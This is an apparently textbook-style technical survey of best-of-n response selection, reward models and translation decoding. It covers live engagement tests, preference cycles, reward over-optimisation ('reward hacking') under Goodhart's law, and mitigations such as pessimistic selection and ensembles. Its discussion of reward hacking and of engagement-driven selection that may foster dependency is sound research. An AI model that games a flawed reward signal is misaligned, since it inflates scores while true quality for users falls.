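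In a thirty-day live test, Chai gave groups of new users either a chatbot without selection or one that used one of three reward models to select its responses. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the response without asking for a new one, and the third whether the user would do both. The table shows the changes relative to the group without selection.

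| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new response | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 without selection, a 30.3% increase would raise the share to about 13%. The company was testing its own product, and the paper still has placeholders for some numbers, but few other experiments measure how best-of-n affects real users' behaviour over weeks.

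The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. People may keep writing because they enjoy the conversation or because the chatbot has misunderstood them and needs correcting. Retention is closer to lasting satisfaction, but it doesn't distinguish people who benefit from the app from people who find it hard to stop using it. Explicit ratings didn't easily solve this problem on this platform, because 84% were the maximum four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%.

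For LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues deliberately kept interestingness separate from the ability to draw a user into further conversation. They also acknowledge that their safety labels miss harms that develop slowly, such as dependency. A rater who sees one response can't observe such harms, and choosing responses by an engagement score may favor the ones that cause them.

### Reducing the cost

Best-of-n takes n times as much computation to generate a response. The candidates can run in parallel, so the user's wait may grow by less. On Chai's app, raising n from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by about 14%, while an artificial delay of one second shortened them by 3% and a delay of two seconds by 6%. The company stayed with four candidates.

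A fixed amount of computation can go toward either a larger model or more samples. Nakano and colleagues found that generating several samples and selecting one was usually worthwhile, and that both model size and the number of samples should grow with the available computation. Their efficient combinations were 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion. Scoring a response can take much less computation than generating it. LaMDA used the same network for both, so each score required processing only a few more tokens after the response was generated.

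A system can also drop weak candidates before finishing them. Suppose it starts 64 responses of 400 tokens each, scores them after 100 tokens and continues only the best 16. It generates 11,200 tokens instead of 25,600, or 56% fewer. Beirami and colleagues credit Sun and colleagues (2024) with speeding up best-of-n this way, a method called speculative rejection. The system may drop a response that starts poorly but would have turned out best. Most reward models learn from finished responses, so their scores for unfinished ones may be unreliable.

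A system can also draw responses one at a time and stop at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a quarter of the reference model's responses reach it, the system needs four draws on average. By the feedback model's scores, this method's win rate is 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. However, its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.39 nats instead of 0.64, and at equal KL divergence best-of-n has the higher win rate. The number of draws is also unpredictable, and on a difficult prompt the model may never reach the threshold.

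Developers can avoid generating n samples for every request by using selection during training instead. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as widely used in the later training stages of frontier models and cites DeepSeek as an example. Meta similarly trained Llama 2 further on responses selected by best-of-n. These examples don't show how often companies select among several responses when they serve users. Generating more samples can also make the result worse, because the feedback model has more chances to mistakenly give a poor response the highest score.

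### When preferences form a cycle

Best-of-n assumes that one number per response can represent what people prefer. This can fail for a group even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose that 100 readers rank three responses as follows:

- 40 prefer A to B and B to C.
- 35 prefer B to C and C to A.
- 25 prefer C to A and A to B.

Response A beats response B by 65 votes to 35, B beats response C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. No set of scores can reproduce these results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If a system always returns the same response, a majority prefers one of the other two.

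Hosseini and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which two players each try to pick the response that more readers prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a way of choosing at random that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the example, it returns A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Against this mixture, an opponent who always plays C wins 60% of the time against A, 25% against B and 50% against C, which averages 50%. Always playing A or B also averages 50%. A simpler rule is to choose the response with the highest average share of votes against the others. This rule would pick B, although 65 out of 100 readers prefer A.

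Best-of-Nash draws n responses and uses a pairwise preference model to compare every pair. It then solves for the Nash equilibrium and returns a response sampled from it. The comparisons take the most compute, since 64 responses require 2,016 of them. The Best-of-Nash paper also proposes a faster approximate solver, but it needs the same comparisons.

To compare the two kinds of selection, the researchers trained a reward model and a pairwise model on the same data from the same base model and chose among 128 responses. An LLM judge compared the results with responses that people had preferred. The expected win rate, which counts a draw as half a win, was 47% without selection, 64% with best-of-n and 68% with Best-of-Nash. If this test used 100 prompts, as the main experiments did, the four-point difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

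Cycles also seem to be uncommon enough that the simpler rule usually works. In 73.8% of the samples examined, the response with the highest average win rate also beat every other candidate, so the equilibrium was to return it. On summaries of Reddit posts, Best-of-Nash had an expected win rate of 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for the simpler rule. The remaining samples don't all reflect cycles in human preferences, because the comparisons came from a preference model that makes errors.

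Hosseini and colleagues prove that the method's result is close to the true equilibrium if the preference model is accurate and the system draws enough responses. But the proof requires drawing more responses than the total number possible, which is astronomical for text, so it offers limited reassurance in practice.

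## When higher scores stop meaning better text

When a feedback model scores many responses, the one with the highest score is often one that the model overrates. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. If a system searches hard enough for high scores, the score can keep rising while true quality levels off or falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

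### Why random errors are not enough

Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected quality of a response with score s is then

s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) ) = s/2

so half of any gain in score is real. Best-of-100 returns a response with an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. A reward model without errors would have found one with a quality of 2.51.

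Errors like these reduce the gain, but they can't make quality fall, because a higher score always means higher expected quality and drawing more responses raises the expected top score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to show that the falls they observed must have another cause.

Quality can fall if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose a second reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 responses correctly but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is nonsense with a quality of −2.

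| n | Average quality with random errors | Average quality with one overrated response in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.07 |

At n = 1,000, at least one sample is nonsense 63% of the time, and best-of-n then returns nonsense. Yet this reward model ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, far better than any real reward model, so a benchmark of ordinary pairs would hardly detect the problem.

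Gao and colleagues think real reward models fail in a similar way, because strong selection picks responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Selection then favours answers far longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

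### An experiment with a stand-in for human judges

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against the smaller models, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

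With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising while true quality rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the average gain in true quality over the reference model, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β·log d)

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast over-optimisation reduces that improvement. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n from results up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so it does more than describe results they already had.

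To find the peak for best-of-n, write the gain as α·d − β·d². Its slope is α − 2β·d, which is zero at

d = α / (2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. By the usual formula for best-of-n, that corresponds to n ≈ 147.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
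| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain, and sampling well past the peak reduces the gain only slightly. The gain would disappear only at a KL divergence of 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Best-of-n over-optimises slowly because its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

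Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. The larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started from better responses and gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The smooth curves average over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the system answered "A sponge" at n = 10, which the stand-in judge rated well. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it returned a sentence about a tornado full of debris, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge and the judge scored much lower. At n = 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes, which the judge rated slightly above the sponge.

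### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n before it achieved the same improvement, and also before it over-optimised. Each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence is unrelated to reward, since a model can, for instance, change its phrasing without making its answers better or worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimised.

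The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal scores from the smaller reward model. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between its score and its true quality than best-of-n did, but its true quality reached a higher peak. Adding the KL penalty used in standard RLHF raised the smaller model's score at a given divergence without improving true quality. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

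The experiment leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want, since the judge's scores were correct by definition. Two reward models with the same architecture may also share errors that a person would notice. People still clearly preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to its single answers, so selecting from 64 answers was better than not selecting at all, but the test doesn't show whether selecting from fewer would have been better.

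### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence from the reference model, the largest achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

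√( min{ log M, K } )

so either the data or the amount of optimisation can be the limiting factor.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which response qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving K nats from the reference model can then raise average quality by at most K/t + t·σ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

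The limit from the data has a similar form. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. If a share p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the system can at best pick the finest of about 2pM known candidates. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ·√(2·log m) above the mean. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

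With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9σ. Moving further than 7.6 nats from the reference model can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the distance to 9.9 nats and the limit on the gain to 4.5σ, which is 14% higher.

This theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why quality falls. Aouad and colleagues show that a system can come close to the limit by constructing a case in which each response's score equals its expected quality given the comparisons. In that case, a higher expected score always means higher expected quality, which isn't true of real reward models.

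To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each trained model, they ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true quality. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit was nearly as good when they sampled from an approximation of the tilted distribution instead of using best-of-n. With noisy labels, √(log M) explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation.

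The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fit about as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger models, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise. Each fit uses ten trained reward models. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so the results don't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also chose the best n using the judge's scores, which a developer with only the reward model can't do. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

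### Whether best-of-n is optimal

A developer can't do much about over-optimisation by changing n if best-of-n is itself a poor way to use an imperfect reward model. Huang and colleagues argue that it can be. They judge a method by the expected true reward of its output, and a reward model by its mean squared error, ε², over the reference model's responses. Their analysis also depends on coverage, which measures how readily the reference model produces the good responses that a system hopes to find. If π* is the better distribution that the system tries to match, the coverage coefficient is

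C = Σ_y π*(y|x) · π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

If π* always gives one response that the reference model gives 5% of the time, C = 20. A larger coefficient means worse coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an expected reward closer to that of π* than

¼ · √( C · ε² )

however many responses it draws. With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit exists because ε² is an average over the reference model's responses. A response that makes up 5% of them can have a squared error 20 times the average, and a system that favours this response is exposed to all of it.

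For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the shortfall by a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / n + √( n · ε² )

The first term falls as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a response as good as those from π*. The second term rises because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as probable, so the mean squared error on its selected responses can be n times as large. The average error is at most the square root of that mean. With the best choice of n, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the limit for any method is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, leaving aside coverage and constant factors. The researchers also construct cases in which best-of-n performs this badly.

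### A more cautious way to select

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. It replaces the exponential in the tilted distribution with a straight line:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{ 0, ( r(x,y) − λ ) / β }

λ makes the probabilities add up to one, and β controls how close the method stays to the reference model. This distribution is the exact optimum when the penalty for moving away from the reference model is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead of the KL divergence. The χ² divergence depends on the squared ratio of the two models' probabilities, so it penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily than the KL divergence does.

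The three-response example from the first section has reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Setting β = 1 gives λ = −0.6, so the method multiplies the three probabilities by 0.6, 1.6 and 3.6 and returns A 42%, B 40% and C 18% of the time. C's multiplier is 6 times A's, compared with 20 times in the ordinary tilted distribution at β = 1, which returns C 42% of the time.

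In practice the system draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. More samples make the approximation more accurate without making the selection favor high scores more strongly. So for a fixed β, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as n grows, although actual quality can fall if it was above the guarantee.

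The researchers tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers. The table shows how much accuracy changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with taking a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini. It lists the four reward models from smallest to largest. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
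|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than a single answer, while the cautious method did about as well as one. The cautious method had no advantage with the two largest reward models. Huang and colleagues report that many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they chose the best β for it but fixed n at a very large value for best-of-n.

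### How win rate changes the answer

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, reaches the opposite conclusion about best-of-n. Block is an author of both papers. The results do not contradict each other because the papers use different measures of success and error.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate against the reference model, and a reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner in a pair. Doubling every reward changes neither measure, nor does it change which response best-of-n selects. It does change squared error, which is one of their objections to using that measure.

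If e is the share of pairs that the reward model gets wrong, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

n · e · log(1/e) + (a term for poor coverage)

The coverage term is the part of π* that gives responses more than about n/log(1/e) times their probability under the reference model. It shrinks as n grows, while the other term rises. Sriraman and Block prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no other method that samples and scores responses can guarantee a better trade-off between these terms than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

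The difference comes from rare, exceptionally good responses. Suppose one system's responses beat 99% of the reference model's and have a true reward of 1, while another's beat 99.9% and have a true reward of 10. The second system is ten times better by expected reward but less than one percentage point better by win rate. The cases where best-of-n does badly on expected reward depend on reward differences among responses the reference model seldom produces, and these differences barely affect the win rate. When win rate is the goal, the more cautious method can also do much worse than the alternative Sriraman and Block propose.

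Win rate suits tasks where people can say which response they prefer but not by how much. It works less well where a few responses could do serious harm, because a slightly disappointing answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal by both. This may explain why caution helped so little on the mathematics problems.

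According to both papers, best-of-n over-optimises if n is too large, and it can't find good responses that the reference model almost never produces. Neither paper gives a developer the right n, because the right n depends on coverage and on errors that are unknown for a new prompt. The guarantees cover the worst case and leave out constant factors, and Sriraman and Block offer no experiments.

Their alternative removes the danger of drawing too many samples. It draws n responses and returns a random one from the top n/m, where m is a fixed number. In the earlier example with one overrated response in 1,000, if n = 100,000 and m = 100, about 100 of the top 1,000 responses are nonsense. The system therefore returns nonsense about 10% of the time, and average quality is about 2.2. Best-of-100,000 would return nonsense almost every time. But a developer still has to choose m, and a poor choice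 limits quality just as a poor choice of n does in best-of-n.

### Finding the right strength of selection

Developers can look for the best n directly if they have some reliable judgements of quality. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses a sample of responses that have both a reward model score and a true quality rating. It replaces each score with its rank u between 0 and 1 and works out how true quality q(u) changes with rank. Since the best of n responses has the rank density n·uⁿ⁻¹, its expected quality stops improving where

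∫ q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and HedgeTune solves this equation for n. Suppose that quality is u − u⁹⁹, which rises with rank over most of the range and then collapses near the top. The expected quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99). It peaks at n = 10 with a value of 0.82, and falls to 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.09 at n = 1,000.

A single solution is enough if quality has only one peak as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that expected quality always changes direction at most once, but this is too general. For example, if the only good responses are those with ranks between 0.65 and 0.75 and those in the top 0.1%, best-of-n returns a good one 10% of the time at n = 1, 15% at n = 3, 2% at n = 20 and 63% at n = 1,000. Quality on the sponge question also changed direction more than once. A single peak is reasonable to assume for averages over many prompts, where Gao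 and colleagues observed it, but not for every prompt.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ·r), where r is the response's reward. At λ = 0 every response has an equal chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With two responses whose rewards are 1 and 2, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3. A developer can therefore weaken selection by lowering λ, without changing the number of samples.

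In a test with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues introduced artificial errors that made true quality fall as the score rose among the top-scoring responses. Even when these errors affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. The researchers also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and tuning λ again avoided the decline in true quality. In runs where the reward model's scores were consistently misleading, the best setting was to ignore them.

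The main drawback is that tuning requires a sample of true quality ratings. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or a larger reward model that is too expensive to run on every request. The tuned setting is then only as good as the model that supplies the ratings, and it may become wrong when the prompts change.

### Adapting to each prompt

One setting can be too cautious for some prompts and too aggressive for others. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose a setting for each prompt from the pattern of the highest scores among its responses. According to their theory, caution is better when many responses score close to the maximum. When few do, the more aggressive exponential weighting of soft best-of-n is better because it picks out those few more effectively.

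The system first rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measures how far each is from 1. It compares the gaps of the top k responses with the gap of the next one, using the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for describing extreme values:

κ = average over the top k of log( gap of response k + 1 / gap of response i )

Suppose that k = 4 and the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Their gaps from 1 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and κ is 0.81. If the five highest scores are instead 0.52, 0.51, 0.505, 0.50 and 0.49, κ is only 0.04.

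The system turns κ into a number α between 1 and 2 (unrelated to the α in the formula from Gao and colleagues) by computing 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant. It then weights each response by

( 1 + (α − 1) · r/λ )^( 1/(α − 1) )

When α = 2, the weight is linear in the reward, as in InferenceTimePessimism. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential, as in soft best-of-n. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.89 in the first example and 1.27 in the second, so the system is more cautious in the first.

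Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n improved accuracy at first and then often reduced it. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism. The pattern was similar on general instructions, where they used another reward model as a proxy for human preferences.

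The method doesn't need true quality ratings for each prompt, but no one can tell from a pattern of scores whether the high ones are correct. Its κ estimate is also unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples, and most systems would draw fewer than that for an ordinary request. Developers must still choose λ, κ₀ and k.

### Using several reward models or relying more on the reference model

Another approach is to reduce the errors themselves by averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble). In the example at the start of this section, half of a gain in score was real. Averaging four reward models with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the real share to 80%. If half of the error variance were common to all four models, the real share would be only 62%, and adding more models could not raise it above 67%.

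Reward models trained on similar data often share errors, such as a preference for length. If every member of an ensemble overrates the same nonsense, the ensemble would still select it. A stricter rule gives each response the lowest score from any member, so one low score is enough to block nonsense that the other members overrate, but it can also block a good response. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Each additional member also adds computation, because it has to score every candidate.

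A system can also protect itself by giving more weight to the reference model. Tempering raises the reference model's probabilities to a power before tilting them by the reward:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r(x,y)/β )

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary tilted distribution. With a larger γ, a rare response needs a higher score to be likely to be chosen, which helps if the reward model's worst errors are on rare responses. In the three-response example with β = 1, raising γ from 1 to 2 reduces the probability of C from 42% to 7% and raises that of A from 29% to 69%. This prevents most of the damage if C's high reward was a mistake, but loses most of the benefit if C really was the best response. Strong tempering also brings back the problems of searching for probable text, including the bias toward short responses.

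## Choosing translations and multilingual answers with learned quality metrics

Machine translation has an unusually large supply of human judgements for training feedback models. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems, and people rate the output. Researchers train models called quality metrics on these ratings, originally so that they could evaluate new systems without paying for new ratings. In this field, a "reference" is a human translation used for comparison, not the reference model that generates the candidates.

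### How the metrics learn from ratings

Older metrics such as BLEU, the best known, compare wording. BLEU counts how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation of the same sentence, so it penalises good translations that use other words. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something everyone could see coming. One human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably" and another that it happened "on cue". Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", and the translation model assigned this version a probability millions of times higher than that of either human translation.

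Learned metrics are pretrained language models adjusted to reproduce people's scores. BLEURT compares a candidate with a human translation and outputs one number. Its first multilingual version was trained on WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2018 for 13 target languages. Because raters use a scale differently, the training scores were distances from the average instead of raw ratings. The next version added ratings from 2019. It also added artificial examples, including random pairs of unrelated sentences, to help BLEURT recognise the very bad candidates that decoders sometimes produce when they sample freely. COMET works similarly but also uses the source sentence, so it can check the candidate's meaning against the source directly.

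A new sentence has no human translation to compare against, so quality estimation (QE) models such as CometKiwi predict the human rating from the source and the candidate translation alone. A QE model is in effect a reward model for translation, trained on ratings instead of comparisons. Some QE models predict direct assessment scores and others MQM scores. Newer metrics also locate errors. xCOMET labels the faulty words, and GEMBA-MQM prompts a general language model to list the errors and their severity.

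### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Reranking is best-of-n with a QE model, which scores each of N candidate translations against the source.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that compares two translations, such as BLEURT or COMET, and lets the candidates stand in for the missing human translation:

1. Generate N candidate translations.
2. For each candidate, compute its similarity to every other candidate.
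3. Return the candidate with the highest average similarity.

If u(y, y′) is the metric's score for candidate y when y′ serves as the human translation, MBR decoding looks for the y that maximises

E[ u(y, y′) ], where y′ is drawn from the translation model

and the average over the candidates estimates this expectation. Likely translations come up more often among the samples and so count for more.

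Suppose that a system has generated three candidates with these scores:

| Candidate | QE score | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.45 |

Reranking picks C and MBR decoding picks A. If C is a fluent sentence that the QE model overrates, its disagreement with A and B is a useful warning. But if A and B both translate an idiom literally and C gets it right, MBR decoding rejects the only correct translation. MBR decoding depends on the translation model being right most of the time, while reranking depends on the QE model being right about its top-scoring candidate.

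MBR decoding also takes more computation than reranking. Reranking N candidates needs N evaluations, while MBR decoding needs about N², or about a million evaluations instead of a thousand for 1,000 candidates. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) point out in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that metrics such as BLEU and COMET are asymmetric, meaning the score can change when the candidate and the stand-in for the human translation swap places. A system therefore can't score each pair only once.

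Comparing each candidate with only a few others saves computation. Freitag and colleagues kept 1,000 candidates but compared each with five, which took 5,000 evaluations and still gave much higher BLEURT scores than beam search. Another way is to rerank the candidates first and apply MBR decoding only to the top-ranked ones. If a QE model keeps 32 of 128 candidates, the system needs 128 + 32² = 1,152 evaluations instead of 128² = 16,384.

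MBR decoding can also choose among outputs other than translations. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models that mark errors in translations. They sampled many sets of error marks for each translation and kept the set most similar to the others, which matched human marks significantly better than the most probable set did. Under the standard similarity measure, a set with one minor error and a set with ten serious errors both have zero similarity to an empty set, so the researchers replaced it with a measure that gives partial credit.

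### Expert evaluations in 2021 and 2022

Freitag and colleagues used MBR decoding to choose among 1,000 candidates from a translation model with 375 million parameters, and professional translators scored the output with MQM error penalties. From English to German, beam search averaged 2.03 penalty points per segment. MBR decoding averaged 1.66 with the newer version of BLEURT, 1.57 with the older one and 1.86 with BLEU. With two other metrics, which compare surface features or word representations, it did worse than beam search. A human translation averaged 0.39, so most of the gap to human quality remained. From German to English, where beam search already made few errors, MBR decoding with the newer BLEURT reduced the average penalty from 0.35 to 0.27.

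The kinds of error also changed. The table shows the number of major errors in English-to-German translation for the categories with the clearest differences.

| Error | Beam search | MBR decoding with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Term unsuited to the context | 151 | 98 |
| Mistranslation | 70 | 58 |
| Awkward style | 66 | 46 |
| Omission | 18 | 7 |

BLEU would have suggested the opposite conclusion, because the translations selected with BLEURT scored 25.4 on it and those from beam search 34.3.

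When a smaller model, with 93 million parameters, supplied the candidates, professional translators rated the MBR output 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.31 for beam search. The samples were apparently too poor to stand in for human translations. Reranking the larger model's candidates with two QE models also produced worse translations than beam search. They were rated 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search, and some had nothing to do with the source sentence. MBR decoding would normally reject an unrelated sentence because it resembles few other candidates, but QE reranking has no such safeguard when the QE model overrates one.

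*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared more methods, again using expert error marks. Its tuned reranker used a weighted sum of four QE models' scores and the translation model's log-probability, with weights chosen to give high COMET scores on a validation set. A two-stage system used this reranker to shortlist candidates for MBR decoding. The scores below have a maximum of 100, for a translation without errors.

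| Method | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.7 | 79.8 |
| Reranking with one QE model | 93.5 | 76.3 |
| Tuned reranking | 96.2 | 86.0 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 94.4 | 83.7 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR decoding | 95.4 | 86.8 |

In Russian, tuned reranking and the two-stage system roughly halved word-choice errors, with almost no increase in other errors. In German, they made far fewer register errors, such as the wrong form of "you", but more word-choice errors, so the overall score barely changed. Reranking with one QE model raised critical errors in Russian from 49 to 80, but its COMET score also rose, from 0.54 to 0.62. A team that relied on COMET would therefore have adopted a system that made translations worse.

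### How current systems select translations

Large language models have since overtaken the small translation models used in these experiments, but selection remains common. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the best systems in recent WMT evaluations used reranking, either when translating or to create training data.

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe the University of Amsterdam's entry, which combined two newer ideas, repeated refinement and pairwise judging by an LLM. A language model translates the text and then revises its latest version seven times, which gives eight candidates. An LLM judge compares every pair in both orders, and the candidate with the best balance of wins and losses is the model's winner. The system does this with both GPT-5.4 and Gemini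 3.5 Flash, then compares each winner with all of the other model's candidates. This takes 142 comparisons per text, compared with 240 for a full tournament among all 16 candidates.

Wu's team chose an LLM judge because the learned metrics did poorly in a preliminary test. The test used about 200 texts in each of two language pairs from the 2025 evaluation. Each text had eight translations from different systems, and the team checked how often each method picked the one with the highest human score. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

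| Method | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| COMET and MetricX models | 14–18% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges | 18–22% | 36–37% |

With so few texts, the difference in Chinese could be due to chance, but the judges' complete rankings also agreed better with people's in both languages. Even the best judge missed the top translation more than 60% of the time. The candidates came from some of the best systems, so they probably differed less than ordinary samples do, and they included no nonsense that a metric could easily reject. Many of those systems may also have used similar metrics already. If so, the metrics wouldn't detect the remaining differences.

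Cohere, a language model developer, reached a similar conclusion. Its report *North Small Translate* (2026) states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human judgments, and it uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results. Large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but older metrics were better at judging individual segments, which is closer to what a decoder must do. However, those metrics had a human translation to compare with, which a decoder doesn't have.

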